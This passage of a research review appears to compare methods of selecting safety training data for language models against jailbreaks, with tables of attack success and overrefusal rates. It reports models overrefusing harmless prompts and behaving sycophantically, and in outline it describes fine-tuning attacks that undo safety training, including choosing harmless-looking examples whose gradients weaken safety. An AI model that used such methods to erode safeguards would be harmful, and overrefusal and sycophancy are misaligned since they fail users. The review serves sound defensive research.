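2. Have three judge models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) label every answer, and count an answer as harmful if at least two of them say so.
3. Drop the prompts with no harmful answers, which show nothing to correct, and those with only harmful answers, which supply no safe answer to train on.
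4. For each remaining prompt, pick one of the model's safe answers at random as the training target.
5. Sort the prompts from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always gave a harmful answer to 5, which left 2,388 that it sometimes answered harmfully. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never gave a harmful answer to 2,504 and always did to 8, which left 2,488.

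There is a mathematical reason for using the model's own safe answers, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, set out with KL divergence. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of that distribution that a safety filter accepts, and $p^{+}$ the distribution that is left once the rejected answers are gone. Any distribution $r$ made up only of accepted answers then satisfies

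$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,p^{+}).$$

The last term is zero only if $r$ equals $p^{+}$, so the model's own safe answers are the safe target closest to what it already does. Answers written by another model are usually further away. A safe answer drawn at random, as in step 4, is a sample from $p^{+}$.

The formula also gives a possible reason why a model might learn more from harder prompts. If a fraction $h$ of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, then $\alpha = 1-h$, and the smallest change that makes the model safe on that prompt is $-\log(1-h)$. This is 0.016 nats when $h$ is 1/64, 0.69 when $h$ is 0.5, and 2.3 when $h$ is 0.9. Unlike entropy and the learning signal in GRPO, it keeps rising when $h$ is above 0.5, because every prompt here comes with a safe answer to imitate.

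Lee and colleagues also have a way to get safe answers when the model rarely produces any. They tell the model that the prompt is harmful and it should refuse, keep the answers that a judge accepts, and then train the model to give those answers without the added instruction. On Qwen3-1.7B, this cut harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts from 51.1% to 29.2%, while refusals of harmless test requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. The method could recover the prompts that Gupta and colleagues drop for lack of a safe answer. They dropped only five and eight, but would drop many more with a model that fails more often.

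### How it compares with the active learning loop

In active learning terms, the 5,000 jailbreaks are the pool, the judges are the oracle, and ranking by harmful rate is the query strategy. Lewis and Gale's program needed an oracle to label which headlines belonged to a category. Here the desired behaviour is known beforehand, because every prompt is a harmful request that the model should not fulfil, so the judges only check whether the model fulfils it.

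They also have to do so for the entire pool before the selection. Choosing about 1,200 training prompts this way takes 320,000 answers and 960,000 verdicts, which makes sense only because automatic judges are cheap.

The prompts are selected only once, so the selection doesn't adjust as the model improves. After a few hundred training examples, the model may already refuse many of the remaining prompts, and identifying them would require a second round of sampling. Difficulty scores for school mathematics went out of date quickly in Li and colleagues' experiments, and nothing suggests that harmful rates are more stable.

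Gupta and colleagues score prompts by failure rate rather than uncertainty, so a prompt with a harmful rate of 0.95 comes near the top of their list, whereas uncertainty sampling would put it near the bottom. They trace their approach to online hard example mining and curriculum learning, and don't cite Settles or other work on active learning. Their approach is more like hard example mining, because the curricula that Bengio and colleagues proposed begin with easy examples.

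### The five training sets and their results

For each model, Gupta and colleagues built five training sets:

- **Hard** has all the remaining jailbreaks, in order from hardest to easiest.
- **Random** has the same jailbreaks in random order.
- **Control** has an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers.
- **Hard-Mixed** alternates the Hard sequence with look-alikes, each paired with an answer in which the model did what the user asked.
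- **Random-Mixed** alternates the Random sequence with the same look-alikes.

They trained a model on each set in file order and tested it after half of the jailbreaks (1,194 for the 8B model and 1,244 for the 3B model). By then, the Hard model had trained on the hardest half and the Random model on a random half. Each jailbreak has the same safe answer in every set. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters to the model and leaves the original ones fixed.

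The tables give attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts, and refusal rates on two sets of look-alikes and one set of plain harmless prompts. Attacks and look-alikes from the same source are side by side. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The second Control row gives results after twice as much training, to match the mixed sets.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training set | WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak look-alikes refused | WildGuardMix attacks | WildGuardMix look-alikes refused | ClearHarm attacks | Plain prompts refused |
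|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 28.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 32.0 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| Control, double length | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 2.9 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 14.3 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

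Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Training set | WildJailbreak attacks | WildJailbreak look-alikes refused | WildGuardMix attacks | WildGuardMix look-alikes refused | ClearHarm attacks | Plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Control | 11.8 | 17.6 | 6.2 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 0.9 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 43.5 |
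| Control, double length | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 3.9 |
| Hard-Mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 1.8 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 13.7 |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused 74–94% of look-alikes and between a third and a half of plain harmless prompts. Control raised refusals of look-alikes by at most ten points, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. The choice of which half of the jailbreaks to train on also made little difference when the training data had no look-alikes.

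Mixing in look-alikes lowered the rate at which models refused them to between 30% and 73%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose by two to six points. On WildGuardMix, attack success for the 8B model was 3.2% before training, 2.9% with Hard-Mixed and 4.4% with Random-Mixed. These figures contradict Gupta and colleagues' statement that attack success stayed well below the original model's on all three tests.

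The remaining overrefusal is much higher than the 2.8% in *WildTeaming at Scale*, where the main training mix had 50,000 look-alikes, compared with about 1,200 here. That result also came from a different model, which was trained on a large amount of general data at the same time, so the number of look-alikes may not fully explain the difference. Still, adding more of them is an obvious next step.

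Another possible cause is that Gupta and colleagues apply hard example selection to only one kind of mistake. They sample four answers to each look-alike, keep the prompt if the model complied at least once, and choose among the kept prompts at random. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time, and it refused about 9% of look-alikes all four times. If refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, fewer than one prompt in 1,000 would be refused all four times. The model's overrefusal is therefore concentrated on particular prompts, and the filter removes the ones it refuses most. Ranking look-alikes by refusal rate, and reversing Lee and colleagues' method to obtain a helpful answer, would treat the two kinds of mistake equally.

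### Hardest or most uncertain

The results provide less evidence about hardness than they appear to, because of how the harmful rates are distributed. The table shows the number of prompts in each model's pool.

| Harmful rate | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 115 | 116 |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 |
| 5–10% | 502 | 465 |
| Under 5% | 741 | 700 |

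Gupta and colleagues don't compare their ranking with uncertainty sampling, so the comparison here is calculated from their counts. The hardest half of the 8B pool contains the prompts with a harmful rate of about 0.094 or more. Uncertainty sampling would instead take the 1,194 prompts with rates closest to 0.5. It would leave out a prompt from the hardest half only if the prompt's rate were above about 0.906, which is as far from 0.5 as 0.094 is. At most 115 prompts have a rate that high, so the two selections share at least 90% of their prompts. For the 3B model, at most 116 of 1,244 prompts differ.

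The experiment therefore can't show whether the hardest prompts or the most uncertain ones are better for safety training. Both selections mainly leave out prompts on which the model almost never fails. If each prompt's harmful rate is taken as the midpoint of its band, the average rate is about 0.38 in the hardest half of the 8B pool and about 0.04 in the other half.

Selecting fewer prompts would allow the two ideas to be tested separately. The hardest tenth of the 8B pool is the 239 prompts with failure rates above 0.6. The tenth closest to 0.5 includes all 197 prompts between 0.4 and 0.6, so the two tenths share at most 42 prompts. Gupta and colleagues saved the model after every 50 training prompts, so they already have one trained on roughly the hardest tenth and would need only one new run to compare the two. A model that fails more often than these two would also have more prompts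 with failure rates near 1.

### A better trade-off or another point on it

With harmless look-alikes mixed in, training on the hardest half gave lower attack success on WildJailbreak than training on a random half, by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 on the 3B. It also raised refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points, including 19 points for the 8B model on WildJailbreak. On plain harmless prompts, the hardest half did slightly better than the random half on the 8B model and worse on the 3B.

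To judge whether this is progress, we can compare Hard-Mixed with a crude alternative that sends each request at random to either the Random model or the Random-Mixed model. Its results fall on a straight line between those of the two models. To match Hard-Mixed's attack success of 5.1% on the 8B model, the alternative would refuse about 58% of WildJailbreak look-alikes, while Hard-Mixed refuses 49%. On the 3B model, it would refuse 75%, compared with 66% for Hard-Mixed. On WildGuardMix, the rates are 55% and 51% for the 8B model, and 74% and 73% for the 3B model. Hard-Mixed refuses less in all four comparisons, though the smallest gap is only one percentage point.

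A developer would have better options than a lottery, such as Random-Mixed with fewer look-alikes per jailbreak. Trade-off curves of this kind usually bend below the straight line, so an advantage of a few points over the line could easily disappear against the actual curve. The four versions trained on jailbreaks also fall roughly on a single curve for each model. On the 3B model, as attack success falls from 6.8% to 3.4% to about 1%, refusals of WildJailbreak look-alikes rise from 52% to 66% to about 91%. This looks more like movement along one trade-off curve than a better trade-off, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that selection shifts the balance towards safety. Settling the question would require testing several mixing ratios for both the hardest half and a random half, and comparing the two curves.

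Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, while the model learns finer distinctions from the wider range of prompts in a random half. A simpler possible explanation is that harder prompts require larger changes to the model, so the same number of look-alikes may no longer be enough to balance them. If so, adding more look-alikes to Hard-Mixed should bring its refusals down to Random-Mixed's level, and would probably also shrink its advantage in attack success.

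### Judge errors among the top-scoring prompts

Ranking prompts by harmful rate can put judge errors at the top, just as ranking examples by loss puts wrong labels there. For example, if the judges consistently mark answers as harmful when they stay in a villainous character but give away nothing useful, a prompt that regularly draws such answers gets a harmful rate near 1. Sampling 64 answers averages out random mistakes but not consistent ones.

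Automated judges may be too unreliable for this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and by its counts people found only 1,437 of them harmful. It then tested four other judges, including Llama-Guard-3, and found them on average only slightly better than a coin toss. Some of the answers came from attacks that make thousands of attempts until the judge flags one, which tends to select false alarms, so judges should do better on ordinary jailbreaks. The paper also found evaluations more reliable when several answers to the same request had been flagged, which supports using harmful rates rather than single verdicts. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) rejected WildGuard as a judge of attack success because it reacts to harmful intent or wording even when the answer doesn't complete the task. Taking the majority verdict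 of three judges protects against a mistake by one of them, but judges may share a weakness and make the same mistake.

The three-evaluator panel in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples. Its false positive rate was under 5% for every model tested, but the share of real jailbreaks it missed ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology.

Missed jailbreaks may be the bigger problem for Gupta and colleagues, because the judges' labels also determine which answers are safe enough to train on. Suppose the model always complies with a certain prompt and the judges independently miss 11% of harmful answers. About seven of the 64 answers then pass as safe, the prompt gets a harmful rate of 0.89, and the training target is one of those seven. The model would then learn to give a harmful answer to one of the prompts it fails most often. The judges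 would catch all 64 harmful answers for fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts, so the paper can't show that these prompts are rare just because only five were judged to fail every time. The paper reports no human check of the labels, although one person could read the targets for the 115 top-scoring prompts in an afternoon.

Some prompts at the bottom of the ranking may be in the pool only because the judges flagged a safe answer by mistake. If the judges wrongly flag 1% of safe answers at random, a prompt on which the model never fails still has a 47% chance of at least one flag. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 39% of the prompts had exactly one flag. Part of the advantage of the hardest half may come from leaving out prompts that were included by mistake.

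Gupta and colleagues use the same three judges to measure attack success after training. If training teaches the model to avoid whatever the judges flag, the judges' mistakes will make the improvement look larger than it is. For refusals they use only WildGuard, because they consider refusal a more regular distinction than harm. But in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a different judge less reliable on refusal than on harm. On answers chosen to be borderline, they agreed with 79% of its refusal verdicts and 91% of its harm verdicts.

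### One run per training set

The paper lists a single random seed, so each result comes from one training run. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if Gupta and colleagues trained again, which is a bigger concern than the sampling of test prompts. WildJailbreak's test set has about 2,000 jailbreaks, so a difference like the 8B model's 2.8 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points from sampling.

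The Control rows suggest that it could change noticeably. Without any safety data, the attack success rate against the 3B model on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on harmless prompts, then rose to 15.7% after more of the same training. Scores closer to zero should vary less. The hardest half also beat the random half on both models and on both large sets of jailbreaks, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

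*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in 150 one-billion-parameter models. All had the same safety training, but the order of the examples differed between runs. Order alone accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks.

Gupta and colleagues attribute any difference between Hard and Random to which half of the pool the model has seen, but the order of the prompts could also contribute. Hard presents its prompts from hardest to easiest, while Random shuffles them. Because the learning rate falls after a short warm-up, most of the largest updates in Hard come from its hardest prompts. The paper reports results only at the halfway point, but comparing the two models at the end of the full run would test for an effect of order without extra training. By then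 both have seen the same jailbreaks, so any remaining difference must come from order or chance.

They acknowledge that they chose the halfway point after looking at the distribution of harmful rates. They argue that the model has little left to learn from the easier half. According to the text, 76% of the prompts in that half have a harmful rate of 5% or less, while the paper's table implies 62%, but most are easy by either figure. Choosing a cutoff from the difficulty scores is less worrying than choosing it from test results, but a curve over all the saved checkpoints would show whether the advantage exists at other cutoffs.

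The test may also favour hard prompts. Gupta and colleagues sampled tokens at random when measuring harmful rates, but took the most probable token at every step when testing. A prompt that fails once in 64 samples will usually get a safe answer under the test setting. If training on easy prompts removes such rare failures, the test results will barely change, although users who get randomly sampled answers would benefit.

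Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, so the results may not hold for other families. Prompt difficulty carries over only partly between models. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, failure rates on individual jailbreaks correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. The tenth of prompts that made one model fail most often still made a model from another run fail 93% as often. A list of hard prompts from one model might therefore work fairly well on another, which would avoid the need to sample most of the 320,000 answers. Training each Llama model on the other's list would test this.

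### Consistency training

Consistency training fixes the same failures without a hardness score. It pairs a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses, with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. In the version that Irpan and colleagues found most effective against jailbreaks, the model responds to the plain request, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response to the wrapped one. The target is again the model's own writing, but from a different prompt, so it exists even if the model fails on the wrapped version every time.

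Irpan and colleagues still selected by difficulty to some extent, because they kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. With one sampled answer per prompt, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time is nine times as likely to pass this filter as one that works 10% of the time. The filter therefore favours hard prompts, using a small fraction of the compute needed to sample 64 answers per prompt. They didn't compare the filter with random selection, so its contribution is unknown.

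The method also causes overrefusal, but the amount varies widely between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success on ClearHarm fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, and the share of WildJailbreak look-alikes that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. For Gemma 2 27B, attack success fell from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of look-alikes answered fell only from 93.3% to 90.5%, with no harmless prompts in the training data. Gupta and colleagues' models refused 79–91% of WildJailbreak look-alikes after training on jailbreaks alone. The two studies differ in their models, judges and tuning. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the one that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate data, whereas Gupta and colleagues list only one. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the overrefusal that Gupta and colleagues had to correct by training on look-alikes.

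*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Gupta and colleagues' paper, extended the idea to four more kinds of failure, including attacks that supply the first words of a compliant answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) brought back part of the active learning loop. The model answers the wrapped prompts afresh at every training step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token of the answer. Against an attacker trained to break each model, this version resisted about 99% of held-out attacks, compared with 87% for fine-tuning on fixed answers. It also largely avoided the damage that fixed answers did to other abilities, which in one case lowered a mathematics test score by 28 points. The prompts stay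 the same throughout, so the gain comes from updating the training signal as the model changes. Gupta and colleagues' method can't do this because it computes its scores only once.

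## Choosing safety data by loss, gradients or internal signals

Ranking prompts by how often the model answers them harmfully requires sampling many answers per prompt and using a judge to label them. Researchers have also scored training examples by loss, by the model's hidden states, and by gradient-based estimates of how an example would change the model, but none of these scores measures how often the model fails.

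### A refusal that fades before the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some of these models seem inclined to refuse a harmful request while thinking about it, then lose that inclination just before they answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff and choose training prompts by its size.

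To measure it, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state. If $h_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$, the probe's refusal score is

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(w^{\top}h_j+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The training data consisted of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, and the probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. In poorly protected models, the score rises during the thinking, levels off, and then drops sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the thinking. In safer models it hardly drops at all.

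The selection score for a prompt is the size of the drop:

$$\mathrm{MS}=I-I',$$

where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the thinking and $I'$ is the score at the end. A prompt whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7. Once the probe exists, scoring needs no judge, but it does need access to the hidden states, which rules out outside researchers working on closed models.

A prompt can be hard without producing a large drop in the refusal score. If the score stays at 0.1 throughout, the drop is zero, even though the model probably complies. The method therefore misses harmful requests that the model never recognises as harmful, much as uncertainty sampling misses confident mistakes. Yin and colleagues reason that a model that already recognises the harm should need only a few examples to learn to refuse. The probe may also be partly detecting the topic rather than an intention to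 refuse, because its training data paired every refusal with a harmful request and every ordinary answer with a harmless one.

The pool was 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and the models were two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
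|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe cases found by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe cases found by a judge | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drops in refusal score | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples, under 2% of the data, removed most of the harmful answers. Attack success was still two to six times higher than with the whole pool, though Yin and colleagues call the results comparable. The smaller set did less damage to other abilities. Training on the whole pool lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.0 and 2.5 points, while training on the 700 examples lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7.

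The paper doesn't report a random set of 700 examples in its main table, text or appendices. Each selection method also uses a different number of examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of quantity. The paper doesn't test overrefusal either.

### What small sets achieve without a hardness score

The missing baseline matters because about 1,000 examples can greatly change a model's safety however they are chosen. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained the same two models on 900 harmful requests, drawn at random from an earlier dataset, and 100 harmless ones. In each example, the model restates the request in its thinking and then judges in one sentence whether it is harmful. If it is, the thinking stops there. Across three sets of harmful requests, the average compliance rate fell from 79% to 17% for the 7B model and from 79% to 10% for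 the 8B.

Compliance fell even further, to 3.3% and 2.1%, when In and colleagues trained on plain refusals, without the added reasoning or the harmless requests. But the models then answered only 55% and 65% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from nearly 100%, and the 7B model's average score on mathematics and coding fell from 72.6 to 55.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yin and colleagues' because the judges and test prompts differ. Still, a small set nearly eliminated harmful answers without any hardness score, so we can't tell from Yin and colleagues' results how much their score contributed.

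How the answers are written may matter more than the choice or number of prompts. In and colleagues also tested SafeChain, a dataset of reasoning traces that a safety classifier had judged harmless. The 7B model's compliance was 70.0% after training on 40,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% after training on 1,000.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They trained two models on three large safety datasets and on random subsets of 2,400 examples from each. Two of these datasets, TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core, contain only harmful requests, while the third, WildJailbreak, also contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on six sets of harmful prompts and the average percentage of refusals on five sets of harmless ones. The last row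 gives the results for Li and colleagues' own dataset.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe, Llama 3.1 | Refused, Llama 3.1 | Unsafe, Qwen3.5-9B | Refused, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
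| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

In five of the six comparisons, the random subset came within 2.5 points of the full dataset on unsafe answers. In the sixth, WildJailbreak on Llama, the subset did seven points worse. Yin and colleagues also drew their pool from WildJailbreak, so it would take an experiment to find out whether 700 random examples would have matched their selection.

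Li and colleagues' dataset, Less is Safer, also relies on internal signals, but it uses them to cover many kinds of harm instead of finding hard prompts. They run each prompt through a language model and pass the hidden states to a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into many separate features. Some features respond to recognisable topics, such as biological weapons. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often on safety prompts than on general ones. The program then builds the set one prompt at a time, each time choosing the prompt with the highest value of

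$$\frac{\text{safety features not yet covered}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

The division keeps long prompts from ranking high just because they activate more features. With this adjustment, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, and a repetitive 212-word prompt about justifying violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

This selection supplies only half of the dataset. The other 1,200 examples are harmless prompts that a language model rewrites until a safety classifier flags them, while checking that they are still harmless. These are hard examples for overrefusal, and Gupta and colleagues did not select for these when they picked their look-alikes. The harmless half probably explains much of the low refusal rate, so the last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the feature score. On unsafe answers alone, random prompts from TRIDENT-Edge did better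 than Less is Safer on both models.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how the advantage over random selection changes with the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, which normally weakens a model's safety training, and mixed in between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Their best method took only refusals of harmful requests, in equal numbers from each category of harm. With 150 examples, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for random selection. With 500, the rates were 7.8% and 8.7%, and with 1,000, 6.3% and 7.1%. Selection would therefore have made little difference in this experiment with a set the size of Yin and colleagues', though a score that measures the model's failures might keep its advantage in larger sets.

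### Protecting a model against later fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the safety training. *Pharmacist*, by Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), selects the safety examples that should best withstand this. The method gives each example $i$ a weight $\gamma_i(w)$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the settings $w$ that solve

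$$\min_{w}\; f\bigl(\theta^{*}(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^{*}(w))\bigr),\qquad \theta^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta).$$

This is a two-level optimisation because each choice of weights leads to a different trained model. It has three parts:

1. Train the model on the weighted safety examples, where $g_i$ is the loss on example $i$. This gives the parameters $\theta^{*}(w)$.
2. Simulate an attack by moving the parameters one step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that reduces $h$, the loss on 200 harmful answers.
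3. Measure $f$, the attacked model's loss on safe answers to the same 200 prompts, and change the weights to reduce it.

Retraining the model after every change of weights would take far too long. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the training in part 1 with a single update to a model that has already had 200 steps of safety training, and treat a term with second derivatives as constant. What remains is a comparison of gradients. An example gains weight if the product

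$$\nabla f\cdot\nabla g_i$$

is higher than average for its batch, which means that training on it would also help the attacked model to give safe answers. Suppose $\nabla f$ is (1, 0). An example with the gradient (0.5, 0) scores 0.5, while one with the gradient (0, 3) scores 0. Expected gradient length would prefer the second example, whose gradient is six times as long, but its update would do nothing for safety. *Pharmacist* is closer to expected error reduction, with known answers and without the retraining.

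Liu and colleagues selected a little under half of two safety datasets, trained Llama 2 7B on the selection, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 further examples, most of them school mathematics problems. They tested five proportions of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, between 0% and 30%. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over the five proportions. TaskVary is an earlier method that picks the safety examples least similar to the customer's data.

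| Safety examples | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All (11,604 and 5,018) | 62.1 | 25.9 |
| Random (5,000 and 2,500) | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| TaskVary (same numbers) | 76.7 | 29.3 |
| *Pharmacist* (same numbers) | 61.6 | 25.9 |

*Pharmacist* matched training on the full datasets and beat random selection by about 3.6 points on both, but the choice of dataset made a difference of about 36 points. A model trained on the selected BeaverTails examples gave harmful answers 55.7% of the time even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful.

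Liu and colleagues also combined their selection with other defences. With T-Vaccine, harmful answers fell from 54.6% with all the data to 51.3% with the selected data. A random selection reached 52.4%, so two thirds of the improvement came from using fewer examples. With two other defences, Vaccine and Booster, the full dataset did about two points better than the selected one.

The gain over random selection also depends on the settings. In the standard test, with 10% harmful data, random selection gave 65.1% harmful answers and *Pharmacist* gave 61.3%. When Liu and colleagues changed the batch size from 10 to 2, 5 or 8, *Pharmacist* gave between 65.8% and 66.2%, worse than random selection. Changing the number of harmful and safe answers moved the result up and down by as much as 2.5 points without a clear pattern. They chose their settings using these same scores, so the standard result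 probably overstates the gain somewhat. But *Pharmacist* also beat random selection on two other models and two other customer tasks, by 2.7 to 5.7 points, so the gain isn't all due to luck.

Selection took 3.87 hours and shortened safety training by 1.72 hours, so it saves time only if developers use the selected data at least three times. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing the data to train other models, but in their experiments each model trained on data it had selected itself. Lowell and colleagues' results with text classifiers are a reason to test first whether the data also works for other models.

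Gradients can also identify the customer examples that weaken a model's safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on them raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. This difference is far larger than any of the gains over random selection described above, though the aim here was to find data that weakens safety.

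*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) turns this into a defence that needs no safety examples. The method discards customer examples with very low or very high loss, then keeps those whose gradient length is closest to the median. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 2.7–6.0%, depending on how much data was kept, compared with 11.8% for random selection and 16.6% without selection. If the aim is to preserve safety while a model learns something else, it may be better to leave out the examples that would change the model most.

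### Side effects on refusals, length and sycophancy

Developers also select ordinary training data by loss or quality, usually to save computation, and check the result by the model's task performance. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, measured what else this selection changes in the model. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on selections from about 300,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, code, advice and refusals. They compared five selectors: random choice, highest loss, an outside quality score, variety of topics, and their own corrected version, described below.

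Zeng and colleagues trace the loss-based selector to hard example mining and the diversity-based one to core-set active learning. Zeng, Yin, In and Liu, each writing with colleagues, argue for small or hard safety sets without citing Settles's 2009 survey. Yin and colleagues appeal instead to LIMA, a 2023 project in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a large model a good assistant.

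Every selector had the same budget, measured in tokens so that choosing long answers wouldn't lead to extra training. The table shows the results with 10% of the pool, averaged over three runs. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false premise or leading opinion.

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average answer (tokens) | Sycophancy errors (%) |
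|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Corrected | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

Models trained on data selected by loss and by quality had task scores within a point of each other, but their refusal rates on harmful requests differed by eight points. Compared with random selection, choosing the highest-loss examples made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. It also made answers 10% longer and raised sycophancy errors by nearly four points. Quality selection made the model refuse more requests of both kinds, a milder form of the overrefusal that Gupta and colleagues saw after training on jailbreaks.

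The reason that task scores can hide such changes is that they reflect only part of what an update does. For one small training step of size $\eta$, the change in behaviour relative to random selection is approximately

$$-\eta\,J\,(\bar g_{\text{selected}}-\bar g_{\text{random}}),$$

where each $\bar g$ is the average gradient of a selection and $J$ describes how refusals, length and other behaviours respond to the model's parameters. Two selections can improve task performance equally while their average gradients push these behaviours in different directions.

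Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause of these changes in the selected data. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality selection as in the pool, and refusal phrases 1.47 times as common, which fits the longer answers and more frequent refusals of the model trained on it. In the loss selection, examples that agree with the user's premise were 1.31 times as common as in the pool, which fits the rise in sycophancy. But refusal phrases were also 1.25 times as common in the loss selection, and the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests. Counting such features therefore doesn't always predict the direction of a change, contrary to the paper's claim. The effect may depend on whether the selected refusals were of harmful or harmless requests.

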